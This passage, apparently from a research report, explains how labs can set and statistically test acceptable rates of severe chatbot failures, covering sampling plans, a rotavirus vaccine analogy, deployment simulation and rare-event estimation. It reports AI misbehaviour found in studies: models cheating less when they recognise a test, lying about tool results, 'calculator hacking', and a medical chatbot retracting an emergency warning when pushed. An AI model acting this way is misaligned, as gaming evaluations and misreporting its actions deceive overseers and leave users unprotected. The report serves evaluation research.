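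A lab cannot add groups indefinitely. Testing ten groups with the 63,000-session plan would take 630,000 sessions, and even a model with a 97.4% chance of passing each test would fail at least one of them about 23% of the time. The lab should therefore choose a few groups where it has evidence of higher risk. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities similarly must meet stricter limits for the risk to places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

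### No worse than the current model

A lab could avoid naming an acceptable rate by requiring only that a new model be no worse than the one in use. This can be sensible. If the current model fails severely in 1 session in 1,000 and the new one in 1 in 5,000, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would leave users with the worse model. The limit holds severe failures to that rate only if the lab also applies it to the current model and is prepared to withdraw or restrict that model.

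*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many AI organisations increasingly rely on comparisons of this kind, which they call marginal risk, but use them inconsistently. One difficulty is choosing the baseline, which could be the lab's own previous model, a competitor's model, or a world without chatbots. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies consider how they expect competitors to behave, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

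Comparing a new version with the one it replaces can also make a bad baseline the standard. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection: "Status quo risks cannot be the aspiration." For example, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 replaced a version that was already too sycophantic, so requiring it to be no worse than that version would have excused much of the update's sycophancy.

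If a lab compares each new model only with the previous one, the failure rate it accepts can rise over time, even if the first model is good. No test can show that two failure rates are exactly equal, so the lab must allow some margin. Suppose the current model fails in 1 session in 10,000 and the lab wants 95% confidence that the new one fails less than twice as often. If the two models fail equally often, the lab would need to inspect about 260,000 sessions from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the new one is within the margin. But if five successive models each reached that limit, the last would fail 32 times as often as the original. The lab can prevent this by comparing every new model with the same fixed rate, but it must still decide what rate is acceptable.

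The comparison is still useful in a cost-benefit calculation. If users already have a model that gives them 9 of the 10 cents of benefit, the update adds only 1 cent per session. With a loss of $10,000 per failure, that justifies at most 1 extra failure in 1 million sessions, rather than the 1 in 100,000 that the full 10 cents would justify.

### What zero tolerance can mean

No finite test can show that a model's failure rate is zero, so a company that announces it tolerates no threats or manipulation can't prove that its chatbot meets that standard. For a chatbot with 100 million sessions a day, even a promise of less than one expected failure a year would require a failure rate below 1 in 36.5 billion sessions. Demonstrating that rate would take about 110 billion sessions without a failure, according to the rule of three, which is three years of the chatbot's entire traffic.

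Zero tolerance makes more sense as a rule about known failures. A lab could promise never to release a model with a known, unfixed cause of severe failure. But a lab that looks less carefully will find fewer causes to fix, so labs still have to decide what rate of undiscovered failures they can accept.

### The rotavirus vaccines

Vaccine developers have faced a similar problem. In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Within about a year, surveillance had linked it to intussusception, in which one section of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. *Rotavirus Vaccines* puts the risk at between 1 in 4,670 and 1 in 9,474 vaccinated infants. Trials before licensing had suggested a link but were too small to establish it. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

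Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and now had to show that it did not carry the same risk. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, explain how the company designed the trial. Half the infants would get the vaccine and half a placebo. Among the first 60,000 infants, Merck expected about eight cases of intussusception even if the vaccine was harmless. The vaccine had to meet two conditions:

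- **During the trial:** cases among vaccinated infants must never reach a boundary that marked a statistically significant increase.
- **At the end:** the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk (the rate with the vaccine divided by the rate with the placebo) must not extend above 10. With eight cases, this meant at most four in the vaccine group.

If the result was still unclear after 60,000 infants, Merck would add groups of 10,000, up to a total of 100,000. In simulations, a harmless vaccine passed 94% of the time. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk reached a stopping boundary 85% or 91% of the time, depending on which RotaShield study the figures came from. In acceptance sampling terms, the producer's risk was 6% and the consumer's risk was at most 15%.

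The final condition was loose, since a tenfold increase would have meant roughly one extra case for every 800 infants, far more than RotaShield caused. The stopping boundaries gave most of the protection, because RotaShield's cases had clustered in the week after a dose, when few would occur by chance.

RotaTeq was approved after a trial of about 70,000 infants, but it still carried some risk. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that later surveillance in some countries found 1 to 2 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants for both RotaTeq and a competing vaccine, Rotarix. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* gives a range of about 1 to 6. Countries continued to use the vaccines. Rotavirus was killing about 215,000 children under five each year, so limited aggregation allows the vaccines' benefits to count against grave harm. Strict safety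 demands also delayed new vaccines, which took eight more years to reach the market.

A lab could follow Merck's example and design its next test to detect a severe failure from an earlier release if it still occurred at the same rate. The lab would need to know that rate, which Microsoft did not publish for Bing's threats. It would also need to learn what happened to its users. Merck completed safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants.

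### Proposed limits for AI

Published proposals for AI risk limits are of little use for judging manipulative sessions. Raman and colleagues include manipulation among eight categories of risk, but their thresholds for it concern AI-assisted fraud that outpaces existing methods and misinformation that causes immediate, severe harm. Under toxicity, they mention chatbots that encourage users to kill themselves, but the thresholds there concern illegal content and output linked to large-scale violence or human rights violations. None of these thresholds is a failure rate per session. Raman and colleagues suggest that others add figures, and their sample wording about the spread of misinformation leaves the percentages as x and y.

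Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The code also calls for thresholds for unacceptable risk, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that the code gives too little guidance on applying them.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies define how much risk they will accept, but not let those limits alone decide a release, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They are concerned with dangers such as biological weapons, for which there is little past experience. Their caution applies less to the rate of severe failures in chats, because a lab can estimate that rate by inspecting sessions, at least when it is near 1 in 10,000. But it applies fully to estimates of the harm that follows a failure, and so to any figure for L.

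They also argue that regulators are better placed than companies to set the limits, because much of the harm falls on other people. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) also opposes leaving the decision to engineers or to companies that certify themselves. It calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, similar to the expert process that produced aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, and reports that no major jurisdiction has done this yet.

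*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies state the maximum risk they will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity, and notes that a company without a stated tolerance still has an implicit one. A company should publish that figure and fix its definition of failure before testing begins.

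## Do the tested conversations represent real use?

A sampling plan limits the risk only for the kind of sessions it samples. If a lab draws 63,000 sessions from a list that its staff wrote, the result applies only to that list. To get a result that applies to ordinary use, the lab would have to draw the sessions at random from ordinary use.

A test that leaves out even a small share of sessions can pass a model that fails too often. Suppose the test omits 5% of a chatbot's sessions, such as those where users upload files. The model fails severely in 1 in 100,000 of the sessions the test covers, but in 1 in 500 of the others. Its overall rate of severe failures is then about 1.1 in 10,000, which is above the limit of 1 in 10,000. It would still have a 97% chance of passing the plan that allows two failures.

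Before release, the new model has no sessions from ordinary use to sample, so the lab has to write conversations, replay old ones or simulate users. Each substitute can distort the measured failure rate differently.

### Tests chosen to be hard

Like GPT-5's harassment score, results on prompts that staff wrote or selected to be hard don't show how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its error rates on difficult conversations "are not representative of average production traffic".

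*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a lab can't turn a score on challenging prompts into a real failure rate by dividing it by a constant. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed replies to 21% of OpenAI's challenging prompts about harassment and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In ChatGPT, disallowed sexual content was more common than harassment, appearing in 0.11% of replies compared with 0.06%. On the extremism prompts, every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0%, but in real use the rate was 0.1 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4.

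Hard tests can also make a new model look better than it is. Some of the failures that staff collect from an old model were partly due to chance, so even the old model would do better on a second attempt. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed conversations selected for harmful chatbot behaviour. The rate of delusional behaviour was 86% in the original replies, most of which GPT-4o had written, and 50% when GPT-4o answered the same messages again. The replay also lacked the original system prompts and memory, which may explain part of the drop. A lab that compared a new model's replies with the original ones could mistake a drop like this for progress.

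### Replaying ordinary conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids this selection by starting from a random sample of real conversations. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
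3. Have an automated auditor search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for a model grader, count each kind of misbehaviour, and use the rates as forecasts.
5. If the lab releases the model, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 categories, including harassment, encouragement of delusions, and lying about the results of a search. To test GPT-5.4, they had it reply to prefixes from conversations with GPT-5.2.

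The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones about six weeks later. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes, so they could not fit the new forecasts to the results. However, a lab deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the earlier forecasts.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases where a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, it got the direction right 12 times (92%). The challenging prompts got it right 7 times (54%), and three of their six misses were the extremism scores that stayed at zero. Including smaller changes narrowed the gap to 20 correct out of 27 for the simulation and 16 for the challenging prompts.

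Forecasts of the rates themselves were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Across 60 comparisons covering three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because a forecaster who knew only that some categories are always far more common than others would also get a high correlation.

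A harder test is to compare the simulation with the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better on average (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Some of the results per 100,000 replies were:

| Category | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
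|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment, including threats | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance, including manipulation | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Encouraging delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two rows show what the method can do, since nobody could have predicted the jump in lying about tools from GPT-5.2's record. But the next three categories are the closest to severe failures as defined here, and the simulation forecast a fall in each when the rate rose, so the old model's rate predicted all three better.

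The largest prediction error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as predicted. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. To remove this source of error, the researchers compared two simulations of GPT-5.4, one with prefixes from GPT-5.2 and one with prefixes from GPT-5.4. The largest remaining difference was about 2.5-fold.

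OpenAI has since fixed one difference in the software that generated the replies, but simulated searches and file edits are still hard to make realistic. In a separate experiment with coding agents, a second model made up the results of the agent's actions, and a grader tried to tell the real version from the simulated one. When the second model had only basic information, the grader mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the model had the original conversation, the matching code and a database of past results, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

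A lab can allow for such errors by requiring a wider margin. If forecasts may be three times too low, as the one for emotional reliance was, a lab that wants a true rate below 1 in 10,000 needs a forecast below 1 in 30,000. This takes about 90,000 simulated replies without a failure, by the rule of three.

The forecasts are also rates per reply, not per session. GPT-5.4 encouraged delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in about 1 reply in 19,000. With ten replies per session, at most about 1 session in 1,900 would include such a reply. Some of those replies may be too mild to count as severe failures.

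### How rare a failure can the simulation find?

The simulation can reveal only failures common enough to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues calculated a detection limit of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000, for new kinds of misbehaviour in the audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations after release. The same reasoning applies to a simulation of that size.

They assumed that the auditor would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours and wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of them, so the chance of missing each one could be at most 0.5%. A behaviour with an expected count of 20 has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, and 20 in 700,000 is a rate of 0.00286%.

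If one occurrence were enough for the auditor to notice a failure, the rule of three would give a floor of 3 in 700,000, or about 1 in 233,000. Requiring ten occurrences is more realistic for an auditor that doesn't know what to look for, but makes the floor almost seven times higher. With 100 million replies a day, a new failure just below that higher floor could occur nearly 3,000 times a day.

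The audit found no new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but there is little evidence that it would have detected any. The researchers found that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but that is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. To estimate rates far below the audit's detection floor, a lab has to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct its estimates for the oversampling.

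### Can outsiders run the same test?

Only the lab has its users' recent conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could use public conversations instead. They replayed conversations from WildChat, a collection of 1 million chats. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed to share their transcripts.

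The public data worked fairly well despite its age. In the main study, forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which one would misbehave more often. An outside auditor could use WildChat to check whether a lab's published forecast is roughly plausible.

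WildChat is less suitable for finding slow manipulation. About 67% of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and people who know that strangers will read their transcripts may avoid sensitive subjects. WildChat also did much worse on failures that arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, because few people used chatbots in these ways in 2023. Sheahan and Carroll want labs to test newer public collections against their own private data.

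### When the users change

Even a perfect sample of last month's conversations may not represent next month's, because new features, world events and school terms change what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. They had drawn conversation prefixes from a long period, and concluded that using only the most recent ones might have been better.

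A new model can change who uses the chatbot. Suppose it fails severely in 1 in 1,000 intimate personal conversations and 1 in 1 million other sessions. If 5% of sessions are intimate personal conversations, its overall rate of severe failure is about 5 in 100,000, half the limit of 1 in 10,000. But if the model is warmer than its predecessor and attracts more people looking for company, the share of personal conversations might double, which would raise the rate to just above the limit.

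The lab can prepare for changes in how people use the chatbot by estimating a separate failure rate for each kind of use and recalculating the overall rate for several plausible mixtures. That won't help with uses that don't exist yet. If the model gains a voice or a permanent memory, the lab can learn little from old text conversations about how it will behave with the new feature.

The lab should also check which users and conversations the sample leaves out. OpenAI's study excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and anyone who had not let the company use their data to improve its models. People with the most private problems may be the most likely to use temporary chats or refuse permission. If so, the sample would contain too few of the conversations where manipulation would do the most harm.

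### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to spot by showing complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each set of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It usually identified the tests by obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

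These figures show that GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked, not that it did so unprompted. In 1.2% to 26.8% of traditional alignment test cases, it mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Deployment simulation came much closer, with rates on all of the study's measures within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

Models differ in how they behave once they suspect a test. The clearest sign of a problem in late 2026 is a quick experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. On a task that tempted it to cheat, the model did so in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1,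 whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

A similar effect on severe failures would make a sampling test unreliable. If a model failed in 1 real session in 10,000 but only a fifth as often when a session looked like a test, its chance of passing the plan that allows two failures would rise from 5% to about 87%.

Other, weaker evidence points the same way. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other dangerous tasks. The first group may have been easier to handle safely. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

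OpenAI found the opposite pattern in agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. A correct explanation of what the test was measuring substantially raised its success rate, and an incorrect one substantially lowered it. A model that guesses the purpose of a test wrongly can therefore look less safe than it is.

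A lab needs to measure the effect of evaluation awareness for each new model, because it can't correct for the effect by adding a fixed margin. Published reports don't always include this measurement. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

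A simple check is to run the same sample of conversations twice, once unchanged and once with a line announcing a test. If the failure rate changes, the lab knows that this model's behaviour depends on whether it detects a test. An unchanged rate is less informative, because the model may have detected the test both times.

### Conversations that get worse over time

Deployment simulation tests one reply at a time. The new model continues a conversation that an older model helped to write, and the simulation stops before the user can answer. This can hide a failure that develops gradually. Suppose a user says that a neighbour is watching the house. The new model would have agreed, and the user would then have gone on to talk about hidden cameras. But the old model suggested innocent explanations, so in the replay the new model continues a calmer conversation. The test can also make the new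 model look worse than it is, if the old model encouraged the delusion and the new one would never have let the conversation reach that point.

Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This is somewhat reassuring about the 20 categories as a whole, since most of them can occur in a single reply. It is weaker evidence about manipulation over dozens of turns, because such manipulation would make up a tiny share of the replies.

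*DelusionEval* shows that models behave worse in longer conversations, even when the conversations are replayed. It uses 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the start of a history, models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Part of this increase could come from models imitating bad replies in the added messages. After allowing for that, Moore and colleagues found that 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points.

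A lab can see how a model itself escalates a conversation only if that model writes all of the chatbot's replies. The user's messages cannot come from an old transcript, because they stop making sense as soon as the new model replies differently. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who answers "yes" to a question that is not in the new model's reply. Researchers therefore use a second model to write the user's messages, with instructions about who the user is and what they want.

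The instructions given to simulated users vary with the purpose of the test. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), 30 invented people with realistic vulnerabilities each reveal their distress in a planned pattern over 16 turns. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tests companion chatbots by having the simulated user push towards a particular kind of unsafe reply, while the chatbot sees only its character description and the conversation so far. It uses 1,300 separate dialogues at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven, to compare failure rates between lengths.

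Tests with several turns find failures that a single question would miss. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical chatbots on WhatsApp with simulated patients. In one exchange, the chatbot correctly warned that a symptom was an emergency, but withdrew the warning when the patient played the symptom down without adding new facts. The chatbot would have passed a test that ended after its first reply.

Simulated users are often easier to deal with than real ones. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had seven simulators attempt the tasks from 1,000 real conversations. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while one version of GPT-5.2 playing the user wrote 2,102. The simulators generally gave more praise, explained their situation more fully and caused fewer misunderstandings, so a test that relies on them may overestimate how well a chatbot handles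 real users.

The errors also differ between groups. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on shopping tasks. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Simulated users can also behave absurdly in long conversations. One in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting with ChatGPT from the ambulance and the hospital.

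Telling a simulated user to apply pressure creates the same problem as hard tests, because the failure rate depends on how much pressure the researchers chose. To estimate a rate for ordinary use, the lab could take a random sample of real opening messages and have a simulated user continue from each. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) suggests training such simulators on real delusional conversations instead of relying on researchers' assumptions about how users behave. The lab could then check the simulator by comparing the current model's failure rate in simulated sessions with its rate in real ones. If the current model fails only a third as often in simulated sessions, a low failure count for the new model is weak evidence that it will rarely fail in real use.

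### Many sessions from the same user

The calculations for a sampling plan assume that each session provides independent evidence, which may be false if testers or simulated users hold several sessions each. Someone with paranoid beliefs may bring them up every time, so the model will tend to fail repeatedly with that person and never with others.

Statisticians measure this with the intra-class correlation, ρ, which is the share of all variation that comes from differences between users. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains how it feeds into the design effect, a measure of how much precision the clustering costs. If each user contributes m sessions:

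design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose 3,000 people hold ten sessions each and ρ is 0.3. When failures are rare, this means that if one of a user's sessions fails, any other session by that user has about a 30% chance of failing too. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 30,000 sessions provide about as much information as 30,000 ÷ 3.7, or 8,100, independent ones. By the rule of three, a test with no failures then rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 2,700, instead of 1 in 10,000.

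According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), putting this reduced sample size into the binomial formula gives only an approximation. The paper recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each user a different probability of failure. In the example, a chatbot with a failure rate at the limit of 1 in 10,000 has about a 27% chance of passing with no failures under the beta-binomial model, compared with 44% under the approximation. Both are far above the intended consumer's risk of 5%.

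The same problem arises when a lab writes many versions of one prompt or samples many replies to it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that a group of perfectly correlated results counts as one observation, while unrelated results each count separately. Tests built from a few people's conversations can therefore have an effective sample size that is much smaller than the number of conversations. If results from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, *DelusionEval*'s 589 histories from 18 people would be worth about 56 independent ones.

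More sessions from the same people help very little. If the 3,000 testers held 100 sessions each instead of ten, the total would rise to 300,000, but the design effect would rise to 30.7, so the equivalent sample would grow only from 8,100 to 9,800. The lab would do better to recruit 30,000 people for one session each.

When the lab replays real conversations from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, it can keep the sessions mostly independent by drawing them at random, because few people will appear twice. It should not choose users at random and take one session from each. That would also keep the sessions independent, but someone who talks to the chatbot for hours every day would count no more than someone who opens it once a month, and the heaviest users may be the ones most at risk.

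## Can failures too rare for random testing be estimated?

Random testing requires many more sessions as the failure limit gets stricter. A limit of 1 failure in 10 million sessions requires about 30 million sessions without a failure. A lab can sometimes estimate the failure rate from far fewer sessions by testing mainly those most likely to fail, then correcting the estimate for that selection.

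### Importance sampling

Statisticians call this importance sampling. If the lab draws n sessions and deliberately picks some kinds more often than they occur in real use, it estimates the overall failure rate as:

p̂ = (1 ÷ n) × the sum, over all sampled sessions x, of [P(x) ÷ Q(x)] × f(x)

P(x) is the probability of session x in real use, Q(x) is the probability that the test draws it, and f(x) is 1 if the session fails and 0 if it doesn't. If the test draws one kind of session 100 times as often as it occurs in real use, each failure of that kind counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the test has some chance of drawing each session that can fail.

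Suppose a model fails severely in 1 session in 10,000, and 99% of the failures occur in a risky region that makes up 1% of sessions, such as those where users describe being watched or followed. About 1 session in 100 fails there, so a lab that tested 10,000 sessions from the region would find about 99 failures, compared with about 1 in 10,000 random sessions. The lab would weight each failure by 0.01, because the region makes up 1% of real use but the whole of the sample. The estimated failure rate is then 99 × 0.01 ÷ 10,000, or 0.99 in 10,000, with a standard error of about a tenth of that. The lab would need about 990,000 random sessions to find as many failures.

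This estimate leaves out the other 99% of sessions. If the lab inspects 10,000 of those and finds no failures, the rule of three only bounds the rate there at about 3 in 10,000, three times the rate the lab wanted to test. The true rate outside the region is about 1 in a million, so the sample will almost certainly contain no failures. But it would also contain none 37% of the time if the outside rate were 1 in 10,000, a rate that would double the model's overall failure rate. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 sessions from outside the region, which would cancel much of the reduction in sample size. Importance sampling can therefore measure known kinds of failure with fewer sessions, but it can't rule out unknown ones.

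The lab also has to recognise the risky sessions. If its filter finds only half of them, the estimate will be about half the true rate, and the lab will not be able to detect the error from the sample.

### Repeating the same prompt

A model can answer the same message differently each time, so one safe reply doesn't show that a prompt is safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply to each request, always choosing the likeliest next word, 1.6% of its replies were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

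Testing each prompt only a few times can also hide differences between models. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models about 225 safety prompts. The models performed similarly with three replies per prompt, but their failure rates differed substantially with 20 to 100. In a preliminary test, about 5.5% of replies failed even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make replies as predictable as possible.

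Sampling replies to one prompt, even 10,000 times, measures only that prompt's risk. For a release decision, the lab needs the average risk across all prompts, weighted by how often users send them. The risk can also change greatly with the exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with one of the rewrites.

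### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A lab can use near misses to forecast failures that its test was too small to find. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by estimating each test prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour. They convert this to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the highest scores often lie close to a straight line:

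ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest-scoring prompts, then extend it to forecast the score that, for example, only 1 in 100,000 prompts would exceed.

In the main experiment, the researchers prompted two Claude models and their base versions for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using results from 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts was to produce the target output. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. To save computing time, most experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence containing instructions, not of harmful help in general.

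Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts. They forecast how often a system prompt would make the model prefer the bad answer, using test sets in which none had done so. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that the straight line continues beyond the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tried it on real users' messages, using WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measuring the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the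 riskiest of 2,050 others.

According to the paper, this can happen when a dangerous kind of prompt is common enough to appear in real use but too rare to appear in the test. The fitted line then describes only the other prompts. Like importance sampling, extrapolation can miss dangerous prompts of a kind the test didn't include, but it gives the lab a precise-looking forecast instead of an obviously loose bound.

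Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its near misses better predict its worst failures. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly for safety did. A lab that used this method would have to repeat its other tests, because the training changes the model.

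### Making failures more common

Other methods deliberately produce more failures, then correct the estimate to account for this. An early paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), estimated how often artificial prompts would make a model produce one particular token (a word or part of a word). Later methods deal with whole replies.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, trained a sampling program to find inputs that cause mistakes. They wrote nine templates for school mathematics problems and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The program began by choosing versions at random. After each of ten rounds, it became more likely to choose names and numbers that had appeared in failed problems. The researchers then used importance weights to estimate the overall failure rate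 from the failures it found.

The mistakes were often highly concentrated. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors came from problems containing the fraction 2/7. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method reached the same precision as random sampling with up to 156 times fewer problems. On another template, where the same model's errors were more common and more evenly spread, the method needed almost as many problems as random sampling.

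The largest saving also depended on how Kim and colleagues defined a failure. They had the model answer each problem 16 times and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong. With four answers instead of 16, the saving on the same template almost disappeared, because random slips obscured the pattern. A chatbot user normally gets one answer, so the savings for severe failures could be much smaller.

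Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to replies instead of prompts. They made an unsafe copy of each model by steering it, adding a vector to its internal activations to make harmful replies more likely. They then sampled replies from the copy and weighted each harmful one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Five hundred replies were enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt.

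The study also tested sycophancy and hallucination in two models, using 20 leading questions for each trait. The method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when the behaviour was rarest.

If safety training has made a failure rare, a lab can partly reverse the training to study it. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested this on versions of Qwen3-8B trained to write more secure code. ALE has three steps:

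1. Compare the model's token probabilities before and after the safety training, then push them in the opposite direction until failures become common.
2. Find a level of amplification at which failures are frequent but the logarithm of their rate still changes steadily.
3. Sample replies at that level, count the failures, and use their token probabilities to calculate how fast the rate falls as the amplification decreases. Extend that trend back to the original model.

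Of the method's 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct sampling, some of which were only a few in 100,000. Each batch needed labels for 1,024 replies, whereas direct sampling could require hundreds of thousands. The method also used many unlabelled replies to choose the level of amplification.

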